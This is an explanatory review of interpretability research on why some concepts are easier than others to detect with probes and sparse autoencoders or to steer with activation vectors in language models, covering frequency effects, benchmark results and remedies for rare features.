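# Why some concepts are easier to locate and steer in language models than others

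## What it means to locate or steer a concept

A concept is anything a person can name and look for in a language model's text or internal state, such as gold, sarcasm or deception. Locating a concept means telling from the model's internal numbers whether it is present. Steering it means changing those numbers so that the concept appears in what the model writes. The same method can locate or steer one concept well and another badly.

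In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tried to steer Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, towards 50 behaviours. On a scale of 0 to 100 for how strongly the behaviour showed in the output, personality traits averaged 90.8, while impersonations of public figures such as Marie Curie averaged 51.4. The model was able to do the impersonations, which averaged 89.1 when it was simply prompted for them.

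The gap is wider with some simpler targets. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, measured how much steering raised the probability of a chosen next word. The probability rose by 0.77 for the concept of continent on a Llama model of the same size, but typically by less than 0.01 for concepts involving parity (whether a number is odd or even).

Some concepts are also harder to locate than others. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) searched Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for internal units that each stand for one concept. They found one for the Golden Gate Bridge, but they found units for only about 60% of London's boroughs, even though Claude could list them all.

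### Activations and directions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in several of these experiments, has 26 layers, and each activation has 2,304 numbers.

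A layer does not replace the activation it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + blockₗ(hₗ₋₁)

Here h₀ is the starting list for the token, hₗ is the activation after layer l, and blockₗ is everything that layer computes. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because each component adds its output to the sum, that output can influence any later component, not only the next one, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains. After the last layer, the model multiplies the sum by a final matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and converts the scores into probabilities. Steering is simple to carry out because a vector that a researcher adds halfway through the layers is one more term in the sum.

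An activation of 2,304 numbers is also a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in that space, and the further an activation lies along the direction for sarcasm, the more strongly it represents sarcasm. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares these directions to sliders that are set anew for each input. The idea predates today's language models. In word vectors from 2013, the difference between "king" and "queen" was roughly the same as the difference between "man" and "woman", so adding one fixed gender vector to "king" or "man" gave roughly the vector for "queen" or "woman".

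Researchers dispute how far the hypothesis holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every concept a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as the circle in which language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can say that any concept that isn't a direction was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim limited to one model, one layer, one concept and one set of test texts.

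Neel Nanda and colleagues took a model trained on records of the board game Othello and used linear classifiers to read the state of the board from its activations. Classifiers that labelled stones "black" or "white" were right 62 to 75% of the time, while those that labelled the same stones "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. A concept may therefore seem hard to locate just because the researcher has defined it differently from how the model represents it.

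Templeton and colleagues assume that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using almost perpendicular directions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that once independent concepts outnumber dimensions, some directions must overlap. This overlap causes interference, so a push along one direction also moves the activation along others.

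### Three tools

To train a linear probe, a researcher collects texts labelled by whether they contain the concept, runs them through the model, and saves the activations at one layer. The probe multiplies each number in an activation h by a weight and adds the results to get a score, w·h. Training adjusts the weights w until the score is high for texts that contain the concept and low for the rest. The probe can then score any new activation. The dataset need not be large. For example, in *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared a range of such methods on 500 concepts with 144 labelled examples for each.

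A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, only a great many activations. It is a small network in two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of values f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, none of them below zero. Each value belongs to one unit of the SAE's dictionary, called a feature, and each feature has a direction dᵢ of its own. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of those directions plus a constant b:

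x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over all the activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes feature values, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token, and λ sets the balance between the two. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. About 65% of the 34 million never activated on a sample of ten million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did.

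The resulting features each have a number and a direction but no name. To name one, researchers gather the texts that activate it most strongly and have another language model describe what the texts have in common. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, warn that such descriptions are often too broad. Wu and colleagues found that the public list of names they used favours concepts tied to single tokens and misses high-level ones. A search for "deception" in a list of feature names can therefore fail because the relevant feature is poorly named.

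A steering vector changes the model's computation instead of reading it. The plainest recipe is the difference of means:

v = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

While the model writes, the researcher replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. The method needs the same labelled examples as a probe, plus a choice of layer and of α, and it returns altered text. The vector can come from elsewhere too, for instance from a probe's weights or from the direction of an SAE feature. Templeton and colleagues held their Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest recorded value, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

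One vector can both detect and steer a concept. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and activations from texts about gold average (3, 1) while those from other texts average (1, 1). The difference of means is v = (2, 0). An activation's score is its dot product with v. The two averages score 6 and 2, so the midpoint, 4, is a natural threshold. A new activation at (2.6, 4) scores 5.2 and is classified as about gold, while one at (1.2, 3) scores 2.4 and is not.

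Steering that second point means adding αv to it. With α = 1, it moves from (1.2, 3) to (3.2, 3) and scores 6.4, well on the gold side, while its second number stays the same. With α = 10, it moves to (21.2, 3), far from any activation in the example, and there is no reason to expect sensible text. Overlap between concept directions causes problems even at α = 1. If the direction for jewellery is (1, 1), the same move raises the jewellery score from 4.2 to 6.2, and the model may start writing about necklaces when the researcher wanted only gold.

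### What counts as success

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If three texts about gold score 6, 5.2 and 3, and three other texts score 4, 2.4 and 2, the gold text scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. In tests by Wu and colleagues, linear probes averaged 0.940 and difference of means averaged 0.942.

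Those scores are high, but a classifier that only counted the words in each text, without using the model's activations, scored 0.914 on the same test. Another language model had written the positive examples, and its word choices helped distinguish them from the negative ones. AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare a concept is. If one text in a thousand contains the concept, a detector can rank nearly every pair of texts correctly and still produce mostly false alarms.

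Locating a concept with an SAE means finding a feature in its dictionary dedicated to that concept. To test for one, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five features most active on the last token, had a model describe each one, and had a person judge whether any description singled out the concept. Failing to find a dedicated feature is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept, because several features can identify it together. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for New York State would together identify New York City, even if the city had no feature of its own.

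Successful steering must express the concept and keep the text coherent and useful. A model that answers every question with "gold gold gold" meets only the first requirement. Researchers therefore score both the presence of the concept and the quality of the text, usually with another language model as judge. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, average a concept score and a coherence score, each out of 100. Wu and colleagues score the concept, fluency and instruction following from 0 to 2 and take the harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three is zero. An output with a perfect concept score and no coherence would therefore get 50 out of 100 under the first method and zero under the second. Bas and Novak report their scores separately. Their score of 90.8 for personality traits measures only how strongly the trait is expressed. Across all the behaviours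 they tested, the coherence of steered text averaged 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting.

A steering score also depends on the settings. In Bas and Novak's tests, the target behaviour grew stronger as α rose, peaked at low to moderate values and then faded, while coherence fell throughout. They steered all 50 behaviours at layer 15. Robertson and colleagues object to the common practice of using one fixed layer, because the best layer differs between concepts and the wrong one can make a steerable concept look unsteerable. They searched over all layers and nine strengths, with up to 50 trials per search. A low score from a study without such a search is weak evidence that a concept is hard to steer.

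Locating a concept and steering it are different tests, and a method can pass one without passing the other. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, probes detected concepts with an AUROC of 0.940, but the same directions scored only 0.098 out of 2 when used as steering vectors. Using labels to choose SAE features raised their AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, while their steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Billa trained a probe that was more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. Lee and colleagues draw a general distinction between a concept being decodable from an activation and the model's later computation using it.

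### Four suspected causes

Researchers suspect that several properties of a concept affect how easy it is to locate or steer. The most obvious is frequency, since a model and an SAE both train on more examples of a concept that appears often in their training text. Polysemy, where one word has several meanings, may mix different concepts in the examples, as when a search for "lead" returns text about both the metal and leading a team. Concreteness is the degree to which a word refers to something people can perceive. People rate it on a scale from 1 to 5, with "gold" near the top and "justice" near the bottom. Level of abstraction is where a target behaviour falls between surface form, such as writing in capital letters, and overall disposition, such as being agreeable or deceptive.

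Concreteness and level of abstraction are different properties, although everyday English uses "abstract" for both. "Justice" is an abstract word, but getting a model to mention justice is a shallow task because a single word is enough. Marie Curie was a person people could see and hear, yet Bas and Novak class impersonating her among the most complex of their targets. Robertson and colleagues cite Bas and Novak for the finding that more abstract concepts are often easier to steer than highly specific ones. That finding is about kinds of behaviour, so it doesn't show whether "justice" is easier to steer than "gold".

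## How much results differ between concepts under the same method

Early papers on steering vectors mostly reported average effects for a handful of behaviours. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to 40 datasets, nearly all for different behaviours, and looked at each test question separately. Most of the datasets came from a collection that a language model had written, with 1,000 questions per behaviour. The behaviours ranged from interest in music to a desire for power. A typical question asks whether the model would agree with a statement, and offers "Yes" and "No" as options A and B.

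For each question, Tan and colleagues recorded the activation at the option letter, once for the answer that shows the behaviour and once for the other answer. The steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of answer. They added this vector at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and measured the gap between the model's scores for the two options. If steering works, the gap should widen steadily as the strength rises, so they fitted a straight line and used its slope to measure the effect of steering.

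Suppose the gap on one question is −1, 1 and 3 at strengths −1, 0 and 1. The slope is 2, so steering works. If the gap on another question is 2, 1 and 0 at the same strengths, the slope is −1, so the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour. Tan and colleagues call such cases anti-steerable. The average of the two slopes is 0.5, which looks like a weak success and hides the opposite effect on the second question.

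Reversals were common. In several datasets, nearly half of the questions were anti-steerable, meaning that steering had the opposite of its intended effect. The slopes clustered around a high value for willingness to accept a new, neutral goal, but split into two clusters for short-sighted preferences about reward.

Some of this variation came from the letter or word attached to the desired answer rather than from the behaviour itself. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training questions so that the desired answer was equally often A or B, and "Yes" or "No". The vectors still worked better for some letters and words than for others, and the favoured option changed from dataset to dataset. It was B for accepting a neutral goal and A for a model's awareness of being a language model. These biases explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but in others most of it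 remained unexplained.

A poor choice of layer doesn't explain the weak results. The main experiments used one layer per model, and when the researchers searched all layers again for the worst datasets, that layer was still the best in almost every case.

### Does the difficulty belong to the concept or the model?

Tan and colleagues ran the experiment on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, which differ in size, architecture and training data. The datasets' steerability rankings were similar in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.769 (1 would mean identical rankings). Rankings were also similar in two other models, one with 70 billion parameters. The researchers concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset rather than the model.

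This finding is about datasets, which makes it weaker than a finding about concepts. Every model got the same questions, so a badly written set would look hard to steer in all of them. Tan and colleagues list three possible explanations for the failures: the datasets are small or poor, the model has no single direction for the behaviour, or the model treats the behaviour as several separate ones.

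The model can also matter more than that correlation suggests. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) tests a curvature-based steering method on four tasks and reports the share of cases steered the wrong way at the best layer for each. For refusal, the share was 71% on a Qwen model, 31% on a Llama model and 25% on a Mistral model. For sentiment, it was 0%, 50% and 47%. Refusal was the hardest of the four tasks on Qwen and the easiest on Mistral. Four tasks are too few to overturn a result from 40 datasets, but this reversal is a reason not to call a concept hard after testing only one model.

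### Five hundred concepts, many methods

Multiple-choice questions are a narrow test, because steering may change which option a model picks without changing how it writes. The AXBENCH comparison by Wu and colleagues used free text and far more concepts, which came from the public list of labels for SAE features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. One label in the full list, "error messages related to system calls and file operations", would be out of place in an answer about holiday plans.

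The positive examples were answers that included the concept while responding to an instruction, and the negatives were ordinary answers from the Gemma model. The detection test also had harder negatives, which used a word related to the concept in a different sense. To test steering, Wu and colleagues gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept and tried 14 steering strengths. For each concept and method, they used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and reported the score on the other five.

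| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (training one direction to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

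These averages show little about how much results vary between concepts, but the head-to-head comparisons give some indication. Difference of means had a 58.7% win rate against the SAE feature, with ties counted as half a win. Although difference of means had a clearly higher average, the SAE feature did at least as well for a large minority of concepts.

Difference of means had an average score of 0.297 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B and 0.178 at layer 20. Each layer was tested on its own list of 500 concepts, so the drop could come from the layer, the concepts or both.

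Choosing the strength separately for each concept is fairer than using one strength for all, but it hides how much the range of usable strengths varies between concepts. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports tests of 150 concepts on three small models. Some concepts went from too little steering to too much within a small range of strengths, while others had a wide usable range. The concept made more difference than the prompt. When the strength is tuned for each concept, one that works only at an exact strength can get the same score as one that works at almost any strength. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) makes the related objection that this tuning can mask how sensitive a concept is to strength.

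### What changed when sparse autoencoders did better

The low SAE scores in AXBENCH drew at least two replies. In one, *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) kept only the features that strongly raised the probability of their associated words when amplified. This raised the average steering score on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20 from 0.293 to 0.546. The filter improves the average by dropping weak features and their concepts, so it doesn't make the dropped concepts any easier to steer.

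In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) took their concepts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". They then looked for SAE features whose activity predicted each tag. They excluded tags with too few posts and features with little effect on the output.

| | AXBENCH | 2026 reply |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Machine-written labels for SAE features | Tags from 11 Stack Exchange forums |
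| Features | A sample from the public list | The 50 best matches between feature and tag |
| Layers of Gemma-2-9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Intervention | Add the feature's direction | Hold the feature at a fixed value |
| Strengths tried | 14 | 20 |
| Instructions per concept | 10 | 20 |

With these changes, SAE steering on several forums came close to the LoRA score from AXBENCH. In one example, the researchers held an "alcohol" feature at a high value and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5 out of 2.

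Prompting, the strongest baseline, still did better than the SAEs, although the paper's full title says that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". Prompting's score also rose on the new concepts, which Jørgensen and Hansen think may be because the model understands the simpler labels better. They took the LoRA and difference-of-means scores from the original benchmark without rerunning either method on the new concepts, so those methods might also have scored higher. The procedure also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a different set of SAEs.

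Still, the reply helps explain the original result. Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their old labels and got scores about as low as before, so the new intervention and strengths can't account for most of the gain. The selected features steered better than random ones even with their old labels, so the choice of feature mattered. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AXBENCH used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept.

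The judge was another source of error. Steering with a "cavalry" feature made the model mention a horse in a sentence about a chicken, but the judge gave the output zero for the concept. Steering with the "spain" feature produced code with Spanish comments, which also scored zero. A concept can look unsteerable because the judge applies its label too narrowly.

### Changing only the extraction method

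Jørgensen and Hansen changed the concepts and the method together, but *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) kept the concepts fixed. It used an existing benchmark of 512 concepts, divided into fears, love of particular places, personas, kinds of expert, and moods.

To find a vector for fear of marriage, researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B 400 prompts asking for its thoughts on general statements about life. Half the prompts began with an instruction to play someone afraid of marriage. Every prompt ended with the same four tokens: a marker that opens the speaker's label, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the label, and a line break. The researchers had to choose which token's activations to use. Earlier work on this benchmark used the closing marker.

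Using the opening marker instead of the closing one raised the score for fears from 10.3% to 74.5% and lowered the score for moods from 99.0% to 72.5%.

Davarmanesh and colleagues then chose the token using attention, the mechanism through which a token draws on earlier tokens, giving each a weight. At each layer, they chose the token that gave the most weight to the role-playing instruction. This raised the average from 49.3% to 78.2%, and raised plain difference of means from 42.1% to 74.4%.

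Davarmanesh and colleagues also changed the labels. An instruction to act afraid of snakes should affect the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" far more than the answer to "What color is the sky?", but standard training labels both examples 1, as if the concept were equally present in both. The researchers replaced the 1 with the amount of attention the chosen token gave to the instruction. With these soft labels, the average reached 94.8%.

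| Kind of concept | Closing marker | Opening marker | Token chosen by attention | Chosen token and soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 10.3% | 74.5% | 72.7% | 91.5% |
| Loves of a place | 20.0% | 76.7% | 77.9% | 95.6% |
| Personas | 62.5% | 46.4% | 62.7% | 93.6% |
| Experts | 54.7% | 36.3% | 78.6% | 96.5% |
| Moods | 99.0% | 72.5% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| All | 49.3% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 94.8% |

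The gap between the easiest and hardest kinds shrank from 89 percentage points to about five. The paper describes the overall gain as nearly doubling the number of concepts steered successfully, but the percentages are average scores, not counts of concepts. A judge marked answers to five questions per concept as 1 or 0, and only the best answer to each question, from up to ten steering strengths, counted towards the score.

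Picking a new strength for every question is more lenient than either the "fair" or "oracle" scoring described in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026). In fair scoring, researchers choose the strength using separate instructions, while in oracle scoring they use the test instructions themselves. With so many scores near 100%, remaining differences between concepts would also be hard to see. Still, trying more strengths explains only part of the improvement. When researchers tried the same longer list of strengths with hard labels, the score for fears rose only from 73% to 76%, compared with 92% for soft labels.

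Fears remained relatively hard on bigger models. Davarmanesh and colleagues tested two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, using hard and soft labels and two dataset sizes. Fears had the lowest score in seven of the eight combinations of model, label type and dataset size. On Llama-3.1-70B with soft labels, they scored 51.7%, and tripling the data raised that to 66.9%. Every other kind of concept scored above 80% with the larger dataset. These results are better evidence of a real difference between concepts than the 10.3% on the smaller model, because the pattern persisted when the labels and the amount of data changed.

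### Telling a hard concept from a badly tuned method

A concept is hard to steer if every reasonable way of finding and applying a vector fails. If steering fails with one token, layer or strength but works with another, the method was badly tuned. Robertson and colleagues argue that a useful vector often exists but takes a lot of work to find.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites Tan and colleagues for the finding that many behaviours are unsteerable even after a search over all layers and strengths. But Tan and colleagues always extracted their vectors at the option letter, so their search didn't cover other tokens. The results for fears show that using a different token can make a whole class of concepts steerable, so the search doesn't prove that those behaviours are unsteerable.

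Changing the method can matter as much as changing the concept. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) covers nine concepts in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks. Intervening on the routing steered strongly towards religion and money, weakly towards law, and not at all towards a chosen language. The router seems to carry little information about language, which explains the failure better than language being a hard concept to steer. When Jørgensen and Hansen used SAE features for particular countries, the model sometimes began writing in the local language.

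Where a model is tested can change how much harder some concepts seem than others. A researcher who tested Llama-3.1-8B only at the closing marker would find moods easy and fears nearly impossible, and might attribute this to fears being more complex or rarer in the training text. Testing at the opening marker would show almost no difference between the two.

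## How often a concept appears in training text

A concept's frequency can matter at two stages. A language model may need many examples of a concept in its training text before it represents the concept in a simple form, such as a direction. An SAE trained on the model's activations may then also need many examples before it learns a feature for the concept. A model can therefore represent a concept well even though its SAE has no feature for it.

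### Whether the model forms a simple representation

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked why models represent some kinds of fact more simply than others. Each fact had a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Miles Davis", "plays" and "trumpet". The dataset covered 25 relations, including a country's capital and a person's mother, with 10,488 different subjects and objects.

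When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", it computes an activation s for the subject at a middle layer. Many layers later, it computes the activation o from which it predicts "trumpet". Merullo and colleagues tested whether a single linear formula could stand in for everything between the two:

o ≈ Ws + b

The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every subject in a relation, so the same formula must map Miles Davis to trumpet and Cat Stevens to guitar. To find W, the researchers took eight example facts, measured how small changes in s affected o, and averaged the results. The vector b is the average of o − Ws. They also multiplied W by one number per relation, because the raw average tends to be too small.

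If the formula holds, it also shows how to change the model's answer. Let o′ be the activation that leads to "guitar". A researcher who wants the model to give that answer for Miles Davis needs to add a change Δs to his activation such that

WΔs = o′ − o

The causality score is the share of such edits that switch the model's prediction to the new answer. Merullo and colleagues preferred it to comparing the formula's answers with the model's. Early in training, a model may predict the same word for almost every subject, and a formula can match those predictions without capturing the relation.

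They then counted how often the names of each subject and object appeared in the same training sequence for OLMo, a family of open models whose training batches can be rebuilt exactly. They searched about two trillion tokens and tested eight versions of each model, saved at different points in training.

A relation's causality score correlated strongly with the average number of times a subject and its object, such as France and Paris, appeared together in the training text (r = 0.82). The correlation was weaker for the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59).

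The average causality score passed 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J (an older open model with 6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. Relations that reached that count early in training already had high scores then. The smallest model needed the most examples, but three models are too few to show that size is the reason.

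The threshold isn't strict, and a model can know facts that fall well below it. When the prompt included a few examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time. The causality score for that relation was 44%, and each star appeared with its constellation about 21 times on average in the whole training set. The model had learned most of these facts without storing them in a form that the formula could capture.

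Merullo and colleagues also tested the reverse prediction by training a program on OLMo to estimate how often an object appeared in training text. The program used the scores for the linear formula along with the model's accuracy and output probabilities. When they applied it to GPT-J, 65% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% for a program that used only accuracy and probabilities. The link between frequency and linear form therefore holds in more than one model. Some estimates were still far off, such as 974,550 mentions for the constellation Boötes, which was actually mentioned 2,817 times.

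All of this evidence is correlational. Relations with high counts, such as a country's largest city, may also be simpler in other ways. The researchers didn't train a model on text with altered counts to see whether its representations changed, but they suggest such changes to training data as a future way to control models.

The thresholds also apply only to facts. Merullo and colleagues left out other associations because they are hard to count. For example, models associate pilots with men, but "pilot" doesn't map to "man" the way "France" maps to "Paris". Sarcasm and deception have no pair of names to count, so these results don't show how many examples a model needs before it represents them as directions.

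### Whether an SAE has a feature for it

Templeton and colleagues noticed that in Claude 3 Sonnet, chemical elements mentioned often in the training text almost always had a feature, while rarely mentioned elements did not. They then measured this pattern in four categories: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Each category had 100 to 200 concepts with one-word names that have few other meanings. To estimate frequency, they searched text similar to the SAE's training data for each name with a space on either side. This overcounts a few names, such as "lead".

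"Scaling Monosemanticity" compared three sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of different sizes. How common a concept had to be to get its own feature depended on the number of alive features, meaning those that still activated on some text after training. In each SAE, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive features.

| Features in the dictionary | Share never active | Alive features (approximate) | One over the alive features |
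|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

The largest SAE has about 12 million alive features. A concept that appears once in 12 million tokens, or about 83 times in a billion, has slightly better than even odds of getting a feature. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens is 83 times rarer. By the same rule, an SAE would need about a billion alive features to have an even chance of including it. If 65% of its features were again never active, it would need about 2.9 billion features in total.

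Templeton and colleagues suggest that this rule may be connected to Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item in a large collection is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. If an SAE learns features for the most common concepts first, one with ten times as many features should reach concepts about ten times rarer. Real SAEs follow this pattern less neatly, because a larger SAE also uses some of its extra features for narrower versions of concepts that a smaller one already covers.

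Rare concepts also require more training data. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of every concept, the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of features. At 1,000 examples per concept, a concept that appears once in 12 million tokens would require 12 billion tokens, and one that appears once in a billion would require a trillion.

Even the largest SAE had no feature for about 40% of London boroughs, although Claude could name tens of streets in many of them. Templeton and colleagues took this as a sign that the model contains many more features than they had found, some of which a larger SAE might recover.

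Their results don't show whether the SAE's training data or the model's matters. They trained the SAEs on text similar to Claude's training data, so a concept that was rare for the SAE was usually rare for the model too. A missing feature could mean that the SAE saw the concept too rarely or that the model represents it weakly. The missing borough features suggest the first explanation, since the model clearly knew the boroughs.

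The rule is also based entirely on names of things people can see or touch. Counting works for "zinc" because most text about zinc uses the word, but a search for "sarcasm" would miss nearly every sarcastic remark. The same SAEs did contain features related to deception and power-seeking, so a concept can have a feature even if searching for its name would miss most examples of it. But the frequency of such a concept is much harder to estimate, so it is also harder to tell which side of the threshold it should fall on.

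### Why SAEs learn rare features slowly

Training improves a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) dictionary in small steps, each based on the average error over a batch of activations. An activation contributes to the update of a feature's direction only if the feature is active on it. If a feature is active on only a small share of tokens, most of the batch contributes nothing, so its average update is small. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) calculate the size of this update in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*.

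Take a feature that doesn't overlap with any other. Let d be its current direction, d* the best direction for it, ρ the share of tokens on which it is active, and η the learning rate. Under ordinary gradient descent, the direction changes at the rate

−ηρ(d − d*)

The remaining error after time t is its starting value multiplied by e^(−ηρt), so the time needed to halve it is proportional to 1/ρ. Halving the error takes 1,000 times as long for a feature active on one token in a million as for a feature active on one token in a thousand.

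The gap grows with the size of the dictionary. If frequencies follow Zipf's law, the most common of 16,384 features appears 16,384 times as often as the rarest, and the rarest feature's error takes at least 16,384 times as long to shrink by the same fraction. Many SAEs train with Adam, which rescales each update according to the size of recent ones. Vafaii and colleagues show that Adam narrows the gap but doesn't close it. In a simplified version of the problem, the slowest part of the dictionary still takes at least 128 times as long as the fastest.

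More training time wouldn't remove the bias completely, because common concepts also take up a larger share of the dictionary. An SAE's training loss is averaged over tokens, so even a perfect feature for a rare concept hardly lowers it. When the dictionary is too small to cover every concept, using a feature to represent a common concept in more detail usually lowers the loss more.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, measured this competition on artificial data, where they knew all the true concepts. They created 800 concepts in ten equal groups, made some groups more frequent than others, and trained an SAE with only 80 features. The number of features a group received was proportional to its frequency raised to the power 1.4, so a group ten times as frequent as another received about 25 times as many features. The SAE also recovered the concepts in the common groups more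 accurately.

### Attempts to recover rare concepts

One remedy is natural-gradient training, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities a model assigns to the data, instead of by how far it moves the parameters. For a rare feature, this amounts to dividing the update by ρ, which cancels the shrinkage. Vafaii and colleagues prove that every feature then improves at the same rate under certain conditions. One condition is that how often the SAE predicts features will be active, alone and together, matches how often they are active when it encodes the data.

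The researchers built an SAE called BeFOND on this principle and tested it on artificial data with 16,384 true features and a dictionary of the same size. It detected the rarest quarter of the features better than any other method they tried.

One test on Gemma-2-2B measured how well a probe could classify texts using only one SAE feature. With 524,288 features, BeFOND matched Google's published SAEs after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with Google's 8 billion. After 50 million tokens, its accuracy was 0.789, versus about 0.774 for Google's.

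That result is an average over 113 classification tasks, so it doesn't show that rare concepts account for the gain. BeFOND also selects active features differently from a standard SAE, using several rounds in which overlapping features compete to explain the activation. This competition could account for some of the improvement. The extra rounds also mean that BeFOND needs more computation to run.

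Another remedy is to change the SAE's training text. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) start with an SAE trained on general text and continue training it on text from one specialised domain. A concept that is rare in general text may be common in that domain, which raises its ρ without changing the training method.

For physics, they began with about 9,200 tokens from physics papers. They used a search tool to find similar passages in a large collection of web text, which gave them 13.9 million tokens for training. They counted a word as covered if it was among the ten words that some feature promoted most strongly in the output. The specialised SAE covered more of the rare words in physics papers than an SAE that had continued training on the general collection, and many of the additional words were physics terms.

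This experiment helps answer the question that the Claude study left open. Both SAEs were trained on the same language model and differed only in their training text, so the model must already have represented some of the rare concepts that the general SAE missed.

Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training objective so that rare failures count for more. Standard training minimizes the average loss over the N examples in a batch. Their tilted version minimizes

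(1/t) log[(1/N) Σ exp(t · Lᵢ)]

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i and t sets the amount of tilt. Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. Their average is 2. With t = 1, the tilted loss is about 3.7, and as t increases it approaches 5, the worst loss in the batch. The SAE can no longer do well by neglecting an unusual example.

With more tilt, rare words made up a greater share of the words that the physics SAE covered. The researchers describe a trade-off in which the tilted SAEs' broader features captured more concepts but gave less precise control over each one. In a separate test on simple children's stories, tilting lowered the largest reconstruction errors and slightly raised the average error.

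The specialised SAE (without the tilt) also helped make a classifier less dependent on gender. The researchers trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it learned to rely on gender. They then switched off the SAE features that contributed to this reliance and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Accuracy for the worst of the four groups was 76.0% with a general SAE and 88.5% with a specialised one. When they also retrained the classifier after switching off the features, the two results were almost equal (89.0% and 89.5%).

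A researcher using this remedy must already know which domain to study, because the search for training text starts from examples of that domain. Muhamed and colleagues warn that a poor set of examples can produce an SAE that misses the relevant concepts. The remedy is therefore more useful for getting better features in a known domain, such as physics or toxic language, than for finding a concept that nobody has thought of.

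Selecting unusual activations automatically would avoid this problem, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared random selection with a method that repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. The second method's features were easier for a language model to describe in 79% of comparisons, but its SAEs reconstructed activations less well. Neither method was consistently better at producing single features that could detect a given concept. The second method tended to pick unusually large activations, which don't necessarily contain rare concepts.

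### Frequency and features that recur across training runs

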